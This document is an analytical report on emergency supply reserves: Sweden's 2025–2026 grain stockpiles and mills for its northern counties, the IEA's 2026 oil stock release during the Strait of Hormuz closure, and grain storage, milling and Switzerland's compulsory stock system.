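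A lack of money explains part of the delay. Carl-Oskar Bohlin, the minister for civil defence, admits in the defence ministry's 2026 strategy for security of supply, *Nationell strategi för försörjningsberedskap*, that rebuilding had been under way "on paper" since 2015 but with very scarce resources until 2022. But Sweden could not have rebuilt its wheat stocks with money alone, because it no longer had staff to manage them, contracts with companies to store them or a law to settle who owned the grain and who could release it. The Board of Agriculture set up a unit for emergency stocks only in September 2025 and was still recruiting for it when it ran the first tender.

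In the 1990s, Sweden could have sold most of the goods but kept a small staff, a few contracts and the law. That would have saved most of the storage cost and might have cut years off the rebuilding.

### Total defence since 2015

Parliament's current total defence decision covers 2025 to 2030. According to the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *New package for stronger civil defence*, spending on civil defence is to rise from about SEK 2.7 billion in 2022 to 19.4 billion in 2028. In 2026 it is about 12.9 billion.

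Civil and military planners have to prepare for at least three months of a war in Europe that seriously affects Swedish society, and they size the reserves for an armed attack on Sweden. Civil organisations should be able to manage mainly on their own resources for at least two weeks of that period. The government describes the three months as time for society to adjust to wartime production and transport, so it expects the war to last longer.

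Sweden advises households to be able to manage for at least a week, compared with three days in Finland. In January 2026, every workplace with five or more employees received a separate guide for companies.

Unlike Finland, Sweden has no single supply agency with its own fund. It divides the work among twelve sectors, each under a lead agency, and 67 authorities have formal preparedness duties. Livsmedelsverket, the food agency, leads the sector for food and drinking water, and the Board of Agriculture builds the grain stocks within it. The energy agency leads on fuel. Socialstyrelsen, the board of health and welfare, leads on medical care, and regions and municipalities must hold stocks of medical products from January 2027. The civil defence agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar (MCF), coordinates the sectors. It was called Myndigheten för samhällsskydd och beredskap (MSB) until January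 2026.

The government's 2026 strategy sets three goals: to keep goods flowing, to make up for interruptions, and to decide who gets priority in a shortage. Stockpiling is only one of its 19 measures. Others concern trade, contracts, repair crews and rationing. The Ministry of Defence considers it neither possible nor realistic to make Sweden independent of imports.

Sweden's rationing and requisitioning laws both date from 1978 and remained in force after the stocks were sold off. They allow the government to ration essential goods and take over vehicles, buildings and fuel, but officials have only begun to review how rationing would work in practice. *Försörjningsberedskap* (2026), an article in a Swedish law journal, cites the government's view that supply in a crisis will be below the peacetime level.

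### Why a grain exporter needs a grain reserve

Sweden exports grain nearly every year. From 2018 to 2023 its farmers harvested an average of 5.2 million tonnes a year, of which people ate about 1 million and animals 2.4 million. Even in the drought of 2018, when the harvest fell to 3.3 million tonnes, Sweden grew three times as much grain as people ate. It seems the country could get through most crises by feeding less grain to pigs and chickens, whose numbers Jordbruksverket expects to fall sharply in a severe disruption anyway.

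Traders also hold large ordinary stocks of grain, averaging 552,000 tonnes on 1 July, just before the harvest. That is almost seven months of what people normally eat, not counting grain on farms. Not all of the traders' grain is fit for bread, and its owners are free to export it or sell it as feed.

The main case for a grain reserve is that Sweden's harvest is concentrated in the south and comes once a year. About 65 percent of it is grown in southern Sweden, where 45 percent of the people live. Dalarna and the counties north of it have about 14 percent of the people and 3 percent of the harvest. A war in the south during harvest could leave the whole country short of grain until the next one. In its 2024 report, the board considered three months too short a period to plan for, because a grain crop takes twelve. It calculated stocks for three, six, eight and twelve months.

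The board also wants the state to own the grain, so that in a sudden crisis the government can use it as it sees fit without first having to buy or requisition it. It wants the stores used only in a shortage that the market cannot handle, because selling the grain at other times would disturb prices.

### 3,000 kilocalories a day

Planners assume that people will need about 3,000 kilocalories a day in wartime, a figure from the food agency that covers both civilians and the Swedish armed forces. Stored grain and wartime farm production should together meet this target, according to *Etablering av beredskapslager för spannmål* (Callisen, 2026), a presentation by the acting head of the board's stock unit. The state also plans to store farm supplies so that this production can continue.

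Bread could carry a good deal of the diet. According to Jordbruksverket, 90 to 95 percent of the population could live on grain alone for three months without nutritional deficiencies. A kilogram of wheat contains about 3,400 kilocalories, so a person living only on wholemeal wheat would need 0.88 kilograms a day. The four northernmost counties, Norrbotten, Västerbotten, Västernorrland and Jämtland, have about 900,000 inhabitants. They would need roughly these amounts:

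| Period | Wheat for half of the 3,000 kcal | Wheat for all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36,000 tonnes | 71,000 tonnes |
| 6 months | 71,000 tonnes | 143,000 tonnes |
| 12 months | 145,000 tonnes | 290,000 tonnes |

Months of cover can also overstate how long a grain stock would last in wartime, because people would replace missing meat, fruit and imported food with bread. Swedes now eat about 0.26 kilograms of grain a day. If grain had to supply half of their wartime energy, they would need 0.44 kilograms, about 70 percent more, so r in the formula would be −0.7. A stock that covers six months of normal consumption would then last three and a half months. The same could happen in Finland, whose government also sets its grain target in months of average consumption.

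Wheat is cheap compared with other forms of defence. At an assumed price of SEK 2,500 a tonne, 36,000 tonnes would cost SEK 90 million. An equivalent reserve for all of Sweden, covering half of everyone's food energy for three months, would take about 420,000 tonnes and cost a little over SEK 1 billion, excluding storage.

Sweden's 2026 budget for all stocks in the food chain, including farm supplies, is SEK 575 million, according to a table Försvarsdepartementet has since published. CBS News' *Sweden to set up emergency grain reserves in country's north* had reported in October 2025 that Sweden would spend this sum on the grain reserves. The budget for food-chain stocks was SEK 50 million in 2025 and should rise to SEK 700 million in 2027 and SEK 850 million in 2028.

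### Wheat for the four northern counties

The government chose to start in the four northern counties, which make up about half of Sweden's area. According to Jordbruksverket's plan for the region, *Mat i hela landet oavsett vad som händer*, they depend entirely on transport from the south for their food. NATO would also move troops and supplies through them to defend Finland and the Baltic states. This military traffic would fill the few roads and railways that bring in food, and an enemy could cut those routes. Jordbruksverket warns that the civilian food supply, in its present state, could become a burden on the armed forces.

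Northern Sweden has about a tenth of the country's dairy cows, and milk is the food it comes closest to supplying for itself. But it has hardly any pigs or chickens and only about 600 hectares of potatoes, and its short summers make it hard to grow grain good enough for bread. According to Land's *Känner hopp om norrländskt lantbruk*, local production in Norrbotten, the northernmost county, covers less than a quarter of the food people need, and only 45 dairy farms remain there.

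For most of Sweden, the board had proposed rotating stocks, in which the state buys wheat from a company and pays the company to store it. The company may sell the wheat in its ordinary business if it always keeps the same amount of equal quality available. This works well where a mill or grain trader already handles wheat every week.

In the north, about twenty companies replied when the board asked in December 2024 whether they could store at least 300 tonnes of grain, but they had no local buyers for bread wheat because northern bakeries buy flour. A company would have to sell the old grain as animal feed, at a lower price, and bring in new wheat from the south. One company was willing to do this and to invest in a store large enough for most or all of the region's needs. For the other sites, the board proposed that the state rent space and replace the grain itself, less often and at a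 higher administrative cost.

Selling the wheat as feed is wasteful in one sense, but it solves the problem of rotating the stock, because the north has too little feed grain and local farmers can use whatever leaves the store. If lorry deliveries stopped, those farmers would also need the grain still in the store, and officials would have to decide quickly whether to feed it to cows or to people.

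The board opened the tender on 15 October 2025. According to Jordbruksaktuellt's *Beredskapslager på plats i norr*, the first stores were in place by 12 June 2026, and the state had framework agreements with companies in all four counties that let it add stores for eight years. The article gives no tonnage. The board planned to seek companies for the rest of the country after the summer and to buy mineral fertiliser, the first of the farm supplies.

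The timing was unlucky because the state would be buying most of its grain after a weaker harvest. The farmers' cooperative Lantmännen had urged the state to build up stocks quickly from the strong 2025 harvest of 6.4 million tonnes. It forecast only 5.0 million tonnes for 2026, though that is still ample for a reserve. Lantmännen trades grain and has an interest in large state purchases, but its advice on this point looks sound.

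The government has also decided to store freeze-dried food in the north (Karlgren, 2026, *Nu ska vi lagra frystorkad mat i Norrland*). Freeze-dried meals cost far more than wheat for the same energy, but they keep for years and need only water to prepare, so they are much closer to a decoupled reserve than grain in a silo.

### Who owns the wheat and who can release it

Sweden had no law for such stocks until 2026. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om beredskapslager av varor i livsmedelskedjan* (2026), in force since 1 July, requires the state to hold emergency stocks of goods in the food chain. The state owns these stocks even when a company stores them. They are meant to secure necessary food and food that is decisive for the will to defend the country. The second group might well include coffee, one of the first goods that officials rationed in 1940.

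Rotating stocks create a legal problem. The company keeps selling the state's wheat and replacing it, so the state's wheat has no separate identity. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might claim whatever was in the silo. The Act therefore extends the state's ownership to the replacement grain. In a crisis, the state can also claim any other grain of the same kind that belongs to the company, up to the agreed amount, ahead of the creditors. These rules don't help if the silo is empty, so the agency can order companies to report what they hold, under penalty of a fine, to find shortfalls in time.

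The government decides what to store, how much and where. It can release the goods if Sweden is at war or in danger of war, or if some other extraordinary event has caused a food shortage or a significant risk of one. The collapse of the computer systems that run food distribution would presumably count as such an event, so the government could release the goods before a shortage began.

The government also decides how to share out the food. The board wants the northern stocks spread widely so that each part of the region has food if an attack isolates it, but an isolated town would still need a decision from Stockholm. The Act does not authorise anyone else to open a store if the government cannot be reached, although other wartime rules may cover this. Regional officials helped to plan the stocks, so at least some of them should know where the wheat is. Company staff have a duty of secrecy.

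After releasing stocks, the government chooses whether to replace them. Parliament has required that stocks exist but has not set a minimum size, so a future government could let them shrink again without changing the law. Finland's government also sets its own targets, but its reserve is financed by a fund and a levy, while Sweden's depends on the yearly budget. According to the Riksdag's *New act on contingency reserves of food*, the Swedish government expects to build up the stocks gradually over a long period, so the work will have to continue through several elections.

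### From wheat to bread

The stores opened before the state had bought any mills for them. The northernmost large mill in Sweden is in Västerås, west of Stockholm. Five companies in the four counties make flour or similar products on a small scale. The counties also have 193 bakeries and pastry shops, but the larger bakeries have no milling equipment. In early 2025, Jordbruksverket had already recommended movable mills that could be placed next to the grain if necessary.

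On 23 November 2026 the food agency began buying the first mill, a modular one for fine baking flour, according to Jordbruksaktuellt's *Nästa steg i beredskapsarbetet i norr*. It plans to buy four simpler wholemeal mills in the spring of 2027. The aim is to produce enough flour and other grain products to meet about half of the energy and nutrition needs of the region's people, with other measures supplying the rest.

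Milling capacity will limit how fast the grain can be released as flour. Supplying 900,000 people with half of a 3,000-kilocalorie daily diet takes about 400 tonnes of wheat a day. If five equal mills ground it all, each would have to process 80 tonnes a day, or more than three tonnes an hour around the clock. White flour would require roughly a quarter more wheat, because the miller removes the bran and germ. The agency is buying in stages and may add more mills, but until then the region could have enough grain for months and be able to mill only a few weeks' worth of flour in that time.

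People can also boil whole wheat and eat it as porridge. This takes a long time and a lot of fuel, and few Swedes would choose it, but nobody would have to starve for lack of a mill while there was grain in the silos. Local officials would need to know this and have a way to hand out the grain.

The agency plans to use the mills in peacetime for exercises, training and local food production. If it does, some people in the north will know how to run them, which matters at least as much as having the machines. After ten years of disuse, the mills would probably need spare parts and newly trained operators before they could run in an emergency.

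Flour then has to reach people. In June 2026 the food agency proposed SEK 90 million for backup generators in northern food shops, according to Nyheter24's *Miljonstöd ska säkra mataffärer i norr vid kris* (2026). At up to SEK 1 million per shop, this would cover at least 90 shops. A generator keeps the freezers and lights on for as long as it has diesel, but it can't restore a failed payment or ordering system. Since July 2026 Swedish food shops with staffed tills have generally had to accept cash, which gives customers another way to pay.

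The northern reserve does well on only one of the four questions about dependence, the one on storage. In its 2024 report, the board acknowledged that grain stocks depend on labour, water, energy, working computer systems and safe transport. It left all of these out of its study, saying they need coordination at a higher level.

### Disagreement about what comes first

Grain without mills is an example of a general problem that Nicoletta Bozzo, JoAnna Persson and Per Becker, of the Swedish Defence University and Lund University, describe in a 2026 study. They interviewed 31 people in February and March 2025, including officials, farmers, food companies, suppliers and volunteers. According to the Swedish Defence University's summary, *How Sweden's food preparedness can be strengthened*, they conclude that neither stocks nor greater self-sufficiency is enough unless authorities and companies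 also share an understanding of the risks, coordinate their aims and agree on who pays.

They turn this into seven practices in three areas. People in the food system need to understand the risks and the system's complexity. They need to align their goals and time horizons, and to communicate and decide more openly. They also need to spread the costs along the supply chain, balance Swedish production against secure trade, and strengthen existing capacity. Becker argues that concrete measures such as stockpiling will hardly work well together until people share this understanding.

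Swedish planning generally uses a three-month horizon. In the government's *Upprätthålla, kompensera, prioritera*, the national adviser on cooperation with business, appointed in 2024, proposed that stocks should generally cover shortages within those three months and that suppliers or users should hold most of them. But the adviser also thinks companies need a longer horizon when planning to switch production, and the Board of Agriculture calls three months far too short for grain. A fertiliser company, a miller and a shop could therefore all follow official guidance and still prepare for crises of different lengths.

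The government agrees with much of this. Its 2026 strategy calls cooperation with business the key to security of supply, and it has told the sectors to analyse their needs together. But it warns the agencies not to let the analysis slow down the work, and says they should act at once where they already know that something essential is missing. Bohlin writes that security of supply is built through contracts, stocks, planning, exercises and prepared decisions, and the government gives priority to the measures that quickly have the most effect.

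In the north, I­n­terviews and common goals would not have put any wheat in the stores by June 2026.

The government was right to buy the grain without waiting for a complete plan. But the board had pointed out the missing mills more than a year earlier, and a different agency was responsible for buying them. With closer coordination, the grain and the mills could have gone north together, at little extra cost and without delaying either.

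The study's thirty interviews can show what people in the food system regard as obstacles, but not how many more days a region could feed itself without those obstacles. The researchers call their result a theoretical framework and suggest using it as a checklist. It would be more convincing after a full exercise in which officials released wheat, ground it, delivered bread and measured how much they had delivered.

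Who pays is the hardest question to settle by goodwill. The researchers find that companies adapt quickly once a crisis begins but have little reason to pay for preparations that benefit everyone else, the same externality that leads markets to store too little. In *Recept för resiliens* (2025), the food industry association Livsmedelsföretagen complains that producers have borne most of the cost of larger stocks, alternative suppliers and their own energy production. It adds that the industry made a loss in both 2022 and 2023, which had never happened before. The association has an interest in securing public money, but a company that is losing money is unlikely to build up stocks for a war that may never come.

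The state buys the northern wheat and pays companies to look after it. It has no comparable arrangement for most of the steps that turn grain into food and get it to households. Lantmännen wants the state to store fertiliser, energy and fuel as well, and notes that only half of the food Swedes eat comes from Sweden. Fertiliser is next on the board's list. Tractors and bread lorries also need fuel, which is the responsibility of another agency in another sector.

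## Emergency oil stocks in the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Sweden's tractors and bread lorries run on fuel from a separate reserve, which companies hold under the rules of the International Energy Agency (IEA). Those rules had their hardest test in 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. IEA members released more emergency oil than ever before. By autumn they were still short of diesel, even though most of their public reserves remained in storage.

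### What counts towards the 90 days

The 90-day rule comes from a 1974 agreement that importing countries made after the 1973 oil crisis. IEA members must also release stocks and restrain demand in a major disruption (IEA, 2013). Canada, Mexico and Norway are net exporters, so the rule doesn't require them to hold any stocks.

According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, members meet the rule in different ways. The United States funds government stocks from its budget. In Germany a separate agency holds the oil. Sweden, Britain and Australia rely entirely on stocks that companies are required to hold, while Finland combines agency and company stocks.

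Some of the oil that counts towards the 90 days isn't an emergency reserve in the usual sense. Members may count the commercial stocks that refineries and traders keep for daily business, and oil in another country if the two governments have agreed on access. As the IEA explains, a company can also buy a "ticket", which gives it the right to take somebody else's oil in a crisis. Tickets are cheap because the oil is already in a tank, but the buyer gets it only if the seller honours the contract and a tanker or pipeline can deliver it.

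In tallies of emergency stocks, a barrel of diesel counts as 1.065 barrels of crude under one method and 1.25 under another. Countries with large refineries tend to hold crude, which costs less to store and can be refined into various fuels. EU countries must hold at least a third of their stocks as refined products, but the American reserve is all crude.

### How members agree on a release

When supply fails, IEA staff estimate how much oil the market has lost, how much companies have in storage and how much spare capacity producers could start up quickly. If the loss is large enough, they may recommend a joint release. Consulting the member countries should take a couple of days, and each country then contributes in proportion to its share of the members' oil consumption. A government can release its own oil or lower the amount companies must hold, so they can sell the difference.

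The IEA describes this system as a remedy for short interruptions and "not a tool for price intervention". Reuters' *IEA discussing further oil stock releases, Birol says* (2026) reports that the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said in March 2026 that no particular oil price would trigger another release. In practice the two aims are hard to separate, because most people first notice an oil shortage as a high price. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports that when G7 leaders agreed on further measures that October, they said they wanted to shield households and businesses from price shocks.

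Officials have practised joint releases since 2002. They hold one of the exercises entirely by email to test whether governments can communicate and collect data quickly, so it prepares them poorly for a crisis in which email has failed.

### Twenty days of normal traffic

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the previous year about 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March exports through the strait were below a tenth of their earlier level, and Gulf producers were cutting output because they could not ship the oil. That day the IEA (2026) announced that its 32 members had unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels. They held over 1.2 billion barrels in public stocks, and companies held another 600 million under government orders, so the pledge was about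 22 percent of the total. The previous record release, in 2022, was 182 million barrels.

Even these amounts are small compared with normal traffic through the strait. The pledged 400 million barrels equalled 20 days of that traffic, and the entire 1.8 billion barrels equalled 90 days. Pipelines and other routes soon made up part of the loss. In May, Commerzbank's *How long will oil reserves last?* (Weidensteiner and Fritsch, 2026) put the remaining shortfall at around 13 million barrels a day, which would use up the pledged oil in 31 days. In early December, nine months after the war began, ships still could not use the strait normally.

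On 19 March the IEA (2026) published a provisional list of contributions totalling 426 million barrels, of which 28 million were extra production, not stocks.

| Country | Million barrels | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | government stocks | crude |
| Japan | 79.8 | government and company stocks | about two thirds crude |
| Canada | 23.6 | extra production | crude |
| Italy | 10.0 | company stocks | refined products |
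| Sweden | 2.1 | company stocks | refined products |
| Finland | 1.8 | no details yet | no details yet |
| All members | 426 | 280 public stocks, 119 company stocks, 28 extra production | 301 crude, 125 refined products |

### How fast the oil came out

IEA members in Asia and Oceania planned to start releasing emergency stocks immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of March, according to an IEA update (2026). In May the release was adding 2.5 million barrels a day to supply, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026).

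IEA members' emergency stocks supplied about 2.5 million barrels a day in May, which only matched the previous record. In March, Hamad Hussain, an economist at Capital Economics, had pointed out that the stocks had never supplied more than that, and he thought even 5 million barrels a day would be hard to sustain without disrupting private deliveries through the same pipelines (Aris 2026, *Strategic reserve releases cannot replace an open Strait of Hormuz*). Members pledged more than twice as much oil as in 2022 but, at least in May, delivered it no faster. Larger stocks would have let them continue for longer, but 2.5 million barrels a day would still have covered only about a fifth of the shortfall of 13 million.

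Over the whole period the rate was lower still. Members had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), or 1.5 million barrels a day over the 218 days since the pledge. Most of this came out early. Birol gave a total of 290 million in July in *IEA Executive Director statement on oil markets*, so releases from then until mid-October averaged only about half a million barrels a day. Governments may have slowed the releases by choice. The United States and Iran had reached an agreement in June that was meant to reopen the strait, and although fighting resumed in July, crude remained easier to buy than in spring.

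The American release fell far behind its schedule. According to Offshore Technology (2026), the government expected to deliver its 172 million barrels in about 120 days, which works out at 1.4 million a day. But Occhino reports that in October, more than six months after deliveries were due to start, about 41 million of those barrels were still undelivered. On these figures, the reserve had delivered an average of about 0.7 million a day, half the planned rate. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to equipment, buyers or policy.

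The US reserve was down to about 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, and was heading for 243 million. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, has warned that drawing it down too far could damage the salt caverns that hold the oil, so some of what remains may not be safe to withdraw.

### What filled the rest of the gap

Before the war, the world was producing more oil than it used. The IEA had expected a surplus of 3.7 million barrels a day for 2026, and 8.2 billion barrels were already in storage or on ships. Losing the surplus did no immediate harm, because it only meant that tanks stopped filling. Together with lower demand and withdrawals from storage, it roughly accounts for the shortfall of 13 million:

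| What closed the gap in spring 2026 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Lower demand than a year earlier | almost 5 |
| Expected surplus that no longer went into storage | 3.7 |
| Withdrawals from emergency and commercial stocks | 3.8 |
| Total | about 12.5 |

The close match is partly luck, since the figures cover different periods and leave out extra production in countries such as the United States and Brazil, but they show the rough proportions. The last row before the total includes the emergency release. World stocks fell by 143 million barrels in May, or 4.6 million a day, according to Xinhua's *IEA says OECD oil stocks fall to lowest since 1990* (2026), so the release supplied roughly half of the oil drawn from storage that month.

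The shortfall would have been larger without routes around the strait. Saudi Arabia sent more crude through a pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu, where exports rose from 2 million barrels a day before the war to over 5 million in early June. The United Arab Emirates has a pipeline that can supply exports of 1.8 million barrels a day from Fujairah, a port outside the strait. It also sent tankers along the coast of Oman with their location transponders switched off.

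China probably helped other buyers more than the whole IEA release did. Although it is not an IEA member and had no duty to help, it cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day, or 40 percent, between February and May. It could do this because it had bought large amounts for storage before the war and its refineries and consumers used less. The cut is not listed separately in the table because it overlaps with the lost surplus and lower demand. In March, Hussain was unsure whether China would draw on its reserves, so IEA members could hardly have planned on such a large cut.

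Lower demand also meant hardship. The IEA found the effects most acute in Asia and the Pacific. The Gulf's lost exports included the liquefied gas that many households cook with. When high prices limit demand, the poorest buyers usually go without first, but governments that ration fuel directly can at least decide who gets it.

Analysts disagreed about how long the stocks could keep filling the gap. On 18 May, Birol said that only a few weeks' worth of commercial stocks remained, according to Reuters' *IEA chief warns commercial oil inventories are depleting rapidly, only weeks left* (2026). Four days later, Weidensteiner and Fritsch estimated that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had 2.6 billion usable barrels, enough to last well into 2027. They counted all 1.2 billion barrels of government stocks and half of the 2.8 billion in commercial stocks.

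Their conclusion seems to assume that OECD countries would cover only their own share of the shortfall, about 45 percent. If those countries had covered all 13 million barrels a day, the oil would have lasted 200 days, until early December. How long the oil lasts also depends heavily on whether companies can use half of their stocks. Refineries and pipelines need some oil in them to work, and Birol may have counted only what companies could spare beyond that.

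### Why diesel ran short

Diesel stayed scarce even as crude became easier to find. According to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), the Gulf exported 3.3 million barrels a day of refined products in 2025, but by mid-March 2026 attacks and a lack of export routes had shut more than 3 million barrels a day of its refining capacity. Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries reduced supply further. In July, Birol warned that diesel and petrol were considerably scarcer than crude because refineries had recovered less than crude deliveries.

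The reserves were poorly suited to this shortage. In the provisional list, only 125 million of the 426 million barrels were refined products, enough to replace the Gulf's normal exports of such products for 38 days. In October, members still had around 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks, including a little over 200 million of diesel, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). The rest was either crude, which was of little use to hauliers until it was refined, or other fuels such as petrol, which were of no use to them at all. A country could meet the 90-day rule with crude alone and still have no diesel for its lorries when refineries stopped.

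Diesel prices reached record highs in many markets that autumn, and the shortage strained relations between allies. President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other countries released more diesel (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months, with a large share of the diesel to come in the first 20 days. They also promised not to restrict energy exports to one another, and Trump dropped his threat (Hürriyet Daily News, *IEA*).

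Most of the 100 million barrels were probably not new. Members had listed 426 million barrels in March and delivered 325 million by early October, leaving 101 million undelivered. JPMorgan analysts also thought the IEA was only speeding up delivery of oil it had already promised. About 41 million of the remaining barrels were American crude, which could not relieve a diesel shortage without spare refining capacity.

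The G7 countries also agreed to stagger refinery maintenance and to press refiners to run their plants harder. These measures raise p, the share of normal supply that continues, and may add more to diesel supply over a winter than the stocks can. Later in October, EU countries pledged 20.5 million barrels of diesel, equal to about six days of the Gulf's former exports of all refined products. According to Euronews' *EU countries pledge 20.5mn diesel barrels as winter supply fears grow* (2026), eleven countries also urged Brussels to ensure that the EU has working refineries.

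### November and December

In October world oil supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Stocks rose by 52 million barrels that month. However, *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (崔, 2026) reports that the increase was at sea, while stocks on land kept falling. Total stocks were still 462 million barrels lower than at the start of the war. Diesel supplies remained tight, and the IEA called the release of emergency diesel over the coming months a "critical bridge" until refineries recovered.

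The strait was still dangerous in early December. Ships with their transponders on were crossing at 6 percent of the pre-war rate, and attackers had struck commercial ships 33 times in November, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Many tankers were hiding their positions, so the count of visible ships greatly understated the flow of oil. The analyst Rory Johnston estimated the actual flow at 10 to 12 million barrels a day, at least half of the 2025 level.

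A surplus would let governments refill their reserves. The IEA's November forecasts imply that supply will exceed demand by about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027. If the whole surplus went into emergency stocks, it would replace 430 million barrels in less than four months. The actual refill will take longer. The American reserve fills at about a sixth of its designed withdrawal rate, so replacing 172 million barrels would take about eight months of continuous pumping, even if the government bought the oil at once. Until the refill is complete, IEA members would enter another crisis with smaller stocks.

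### How much the release achieved

The IEA credits the release, along with alternative routes and adaptable refiners, with preventing a much deeper fall in demand. The timing of the release supports this view, since it was running at 2.5 million barrels a day in May, while Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were still expanding their exports around the strait. Without it, and with no extra oil from companies, consumers would have had to cut their use by about 7.5 million barrels a day that month instead of 5 million. Companies might have sold more from their own stocks, but those were already falling fast.

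Hussain argued before the release began that it could give only temporary relief, because the oil would run out while the strait was still closed. If Gulf exports had recovered within a month, the loss would have been about 350 million barrels, which the release could have covered. A longer war could remove more oil than members held. Prices are weak evidence for either view. They fell below $100 a barrel on reports that a release was coming, but attacks on three more tankers made traders nervous again that day. In early April, with the release under way, an important crude price reached a record $144.

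Both accounts can be true, and the IEA says that only reopening the strait would solve the problem. The release probably spared consumers a good deal of hardship in the spring, though lower demand and the end of the surplus each did more. By autumn, it was doing little for the supply of diesel, the scarcest fuel. More diesel in storage or more refineries able to run would have changed that, but a larger reserve of crude would not have.

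### Markets, refineries and ships

All this oil reached people through ordinary traders, pipelines, tankers and refineries. In the IEA's view, restoring traffic through the strait required insurance and physical protection for ships. By October, hiring a very large tanker from the Gulf to Asia cost nearly $1.4 million a day, a record, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Someone could still arrange and pay for such a voyage, which shows that much of the commercial system was working.

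People also adapted quickly because they had the skills and equipment. Refiners in the United States and Europe changed their output to make more jet fuel, and Atlantic exporters redirected cargoes to Asia. If an AI-run economy failed, the oil and tankers might still be in place, but few people might be able to organise such changes.

Most oil production continued even during what the IEA calls the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, but on the IEA's figures it still covered about 94 percent of normal use. Demand fell by about 4 percent, so stocks had to provide only 2 or 3 percent. If supply covered only half of normal use and rationing saved a quarter, stocks would have to provide the remaining quarter. For the OECD countries alone, that would be nearly 12 million barrels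 a day, almost five times the rate that IEA members reached in May.

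## Grain, seed and fertiliser reserves

Stored wheat, like crude oil, is of little use to most people until someone processes it. Seed, fertiliser and farm diesel contribute to the food supply even less directly, but in a crisis that lasts beyond the next harvest, a tonne of any of them may feed more people than a tonne of wheat.

### From silo to bread

Farmers in northern Europe often harvest wheat that is 18 to 20 percent water, and grain that damp can go mouldy within weeks. The German trader Rudolf Peters' purchase terms, *RPL-Abrechnungsbedingungen für Getreide- und Rapseinkäufe zur Ernte 2026* (2026), set the limit for wheat at 14.5 percent, with deductions for anything wetter. For storage over several years, operators usually aim for 13 percent or less. Drying a tonne from 19 to 14 percent removes 58 kilograms of water and takes roughly eight litres of heating oil.

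Dry grain also has to be kept cool. Insects hardly breed below about 15 °C, so operators run fans on cold nights until the whole silo has cooled. Dry, cool wheat stays edible for years, although it slowly loses baking quality and the ability to sprout. If the power failed in February, a full silo could stand for months without electricity, but in a wet August, farmers without working dryers could lose much of the new harvest before it reached a silo.

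A miller who holds reserve grain can rotate it easily by grinding the oldest wheat first. Rotation gets harder the farther the grain is from a mill, as the Swedish state found in its northern counties.

Milling is the first step after storage that a town cannot manage without electricity and skilled people. An industrial mill uses about 70 kilowatt hours per tonne. The four northern Swedish counties need about 400 tonnes of wheat a day to supply half of their people's diet, so their mills would use 28,000 kilowatt hours a day. Diesel generators could produce that from about 8,000 litres of fuel, or less than a centilitre per person. Fuel for milling is a small problem if somebody has set it aside, and the main constraints are mills, generators and millers.

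In August 2026, Norway's food workers' union and employers settled a pay dispute around midnight, just in time to prevent a strike at mills and feed factories. According to NRK's *Ingen streik i mølleindustrien* (2026), a strike could have caused shortages of flour and bread, and later of animal feed. This could have happened even with the silos, machines and power supply in working order. In an AI-run economy where few people could run a mill without software, a computer failure could stop the mills as a strike would, and negotiators could not resolve it.

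Flour doesn't keep as long as grain. Wholemeal goes rancid within months and white flour lasts about a year, so a country that wants a long-lasting reserve has to store wheat and grind it later. Baking takes several times as much energy per kilogram as milling, and it also requires clean water and yeast. Households with a stove can make flatbread or porridge, which need no yeast.

Bread goes stale in a few days, so bakeries need lorries, diesel and drivers almost every day. Planners seem to give this last step of distribution the least thought. A report covered by Kommunal Rapport (2026) in November found that the Norwegian authorities' plans put too little weight on how people would get food in a crisis.

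### Switzerland's compulsory stocks

Switzerland leaves nearly all of this chain, including the reserves, to companies. The Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES) signs a contract with each firm that has to hold stocks. The contract sets which goods the firm must hold, how much, of what quality and where. Under the country's supply act, *NESA 2016*, the contract also covers insurance, the replacement of old stock and, where relevant, a penalty for breach. Inspectors check the stores from time to time.

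A separate organisation runs the system for each trade. FONES's *Organisation* (2024) names réservesuisse for food and animal feed and Agricura for nitrogen fertiliser. These bodies manage guarantee funds. Companies pay a levy into the funds, mainly when they import the goods, and the funds pay stockholders for storage and for losses when the price of the stored goods falls. The companies pass the levy on to their customers.

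Every importer pays the levy, so a firm gains no cost advantage over its competitors by holding smaller stocks. The levy also fits the goods better than Finland's, which falls mostly on electricity, because Swiss people who eat bread pay for the bread wheat. However, a levy on imports raises the least money when imports stop, so the funds need enough money in hand to get through a long blockade.

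According to FONES's *Range of compulsory stocks*, the food, feed and fertiliser stocks cover normal demand for two to four months, depending on the product. The tonnages and required cover below come from a 2024 FONES list. The last column shows how many days each food stock could feed all 9.1 million inhabitants at 3,000 kilocalories per person a day, the amount Swedish planners assume for wartime.

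| Good | Tonnes | Required cover | Days of a full diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread wheat | 160,000 | 4 months | 20 |
| Wheat for either food or feed | 140,000 | 3 months | 17 |
| Durum wheat | 23,000 | 4 months | 3 |
| Rice | 16,400 | 4 months | 2 |
| Sugar | 55,000 | 3 months | 8 |
| Cooking oils and fats | 35,000 | 4 months | 11 |
| Coffee | 18,750 | 3 months | 0 |
| Protein feed | 93,000 | 2 months | – |
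| Nitrogen fertiliser | 17,000 | a third of a growing season | – |

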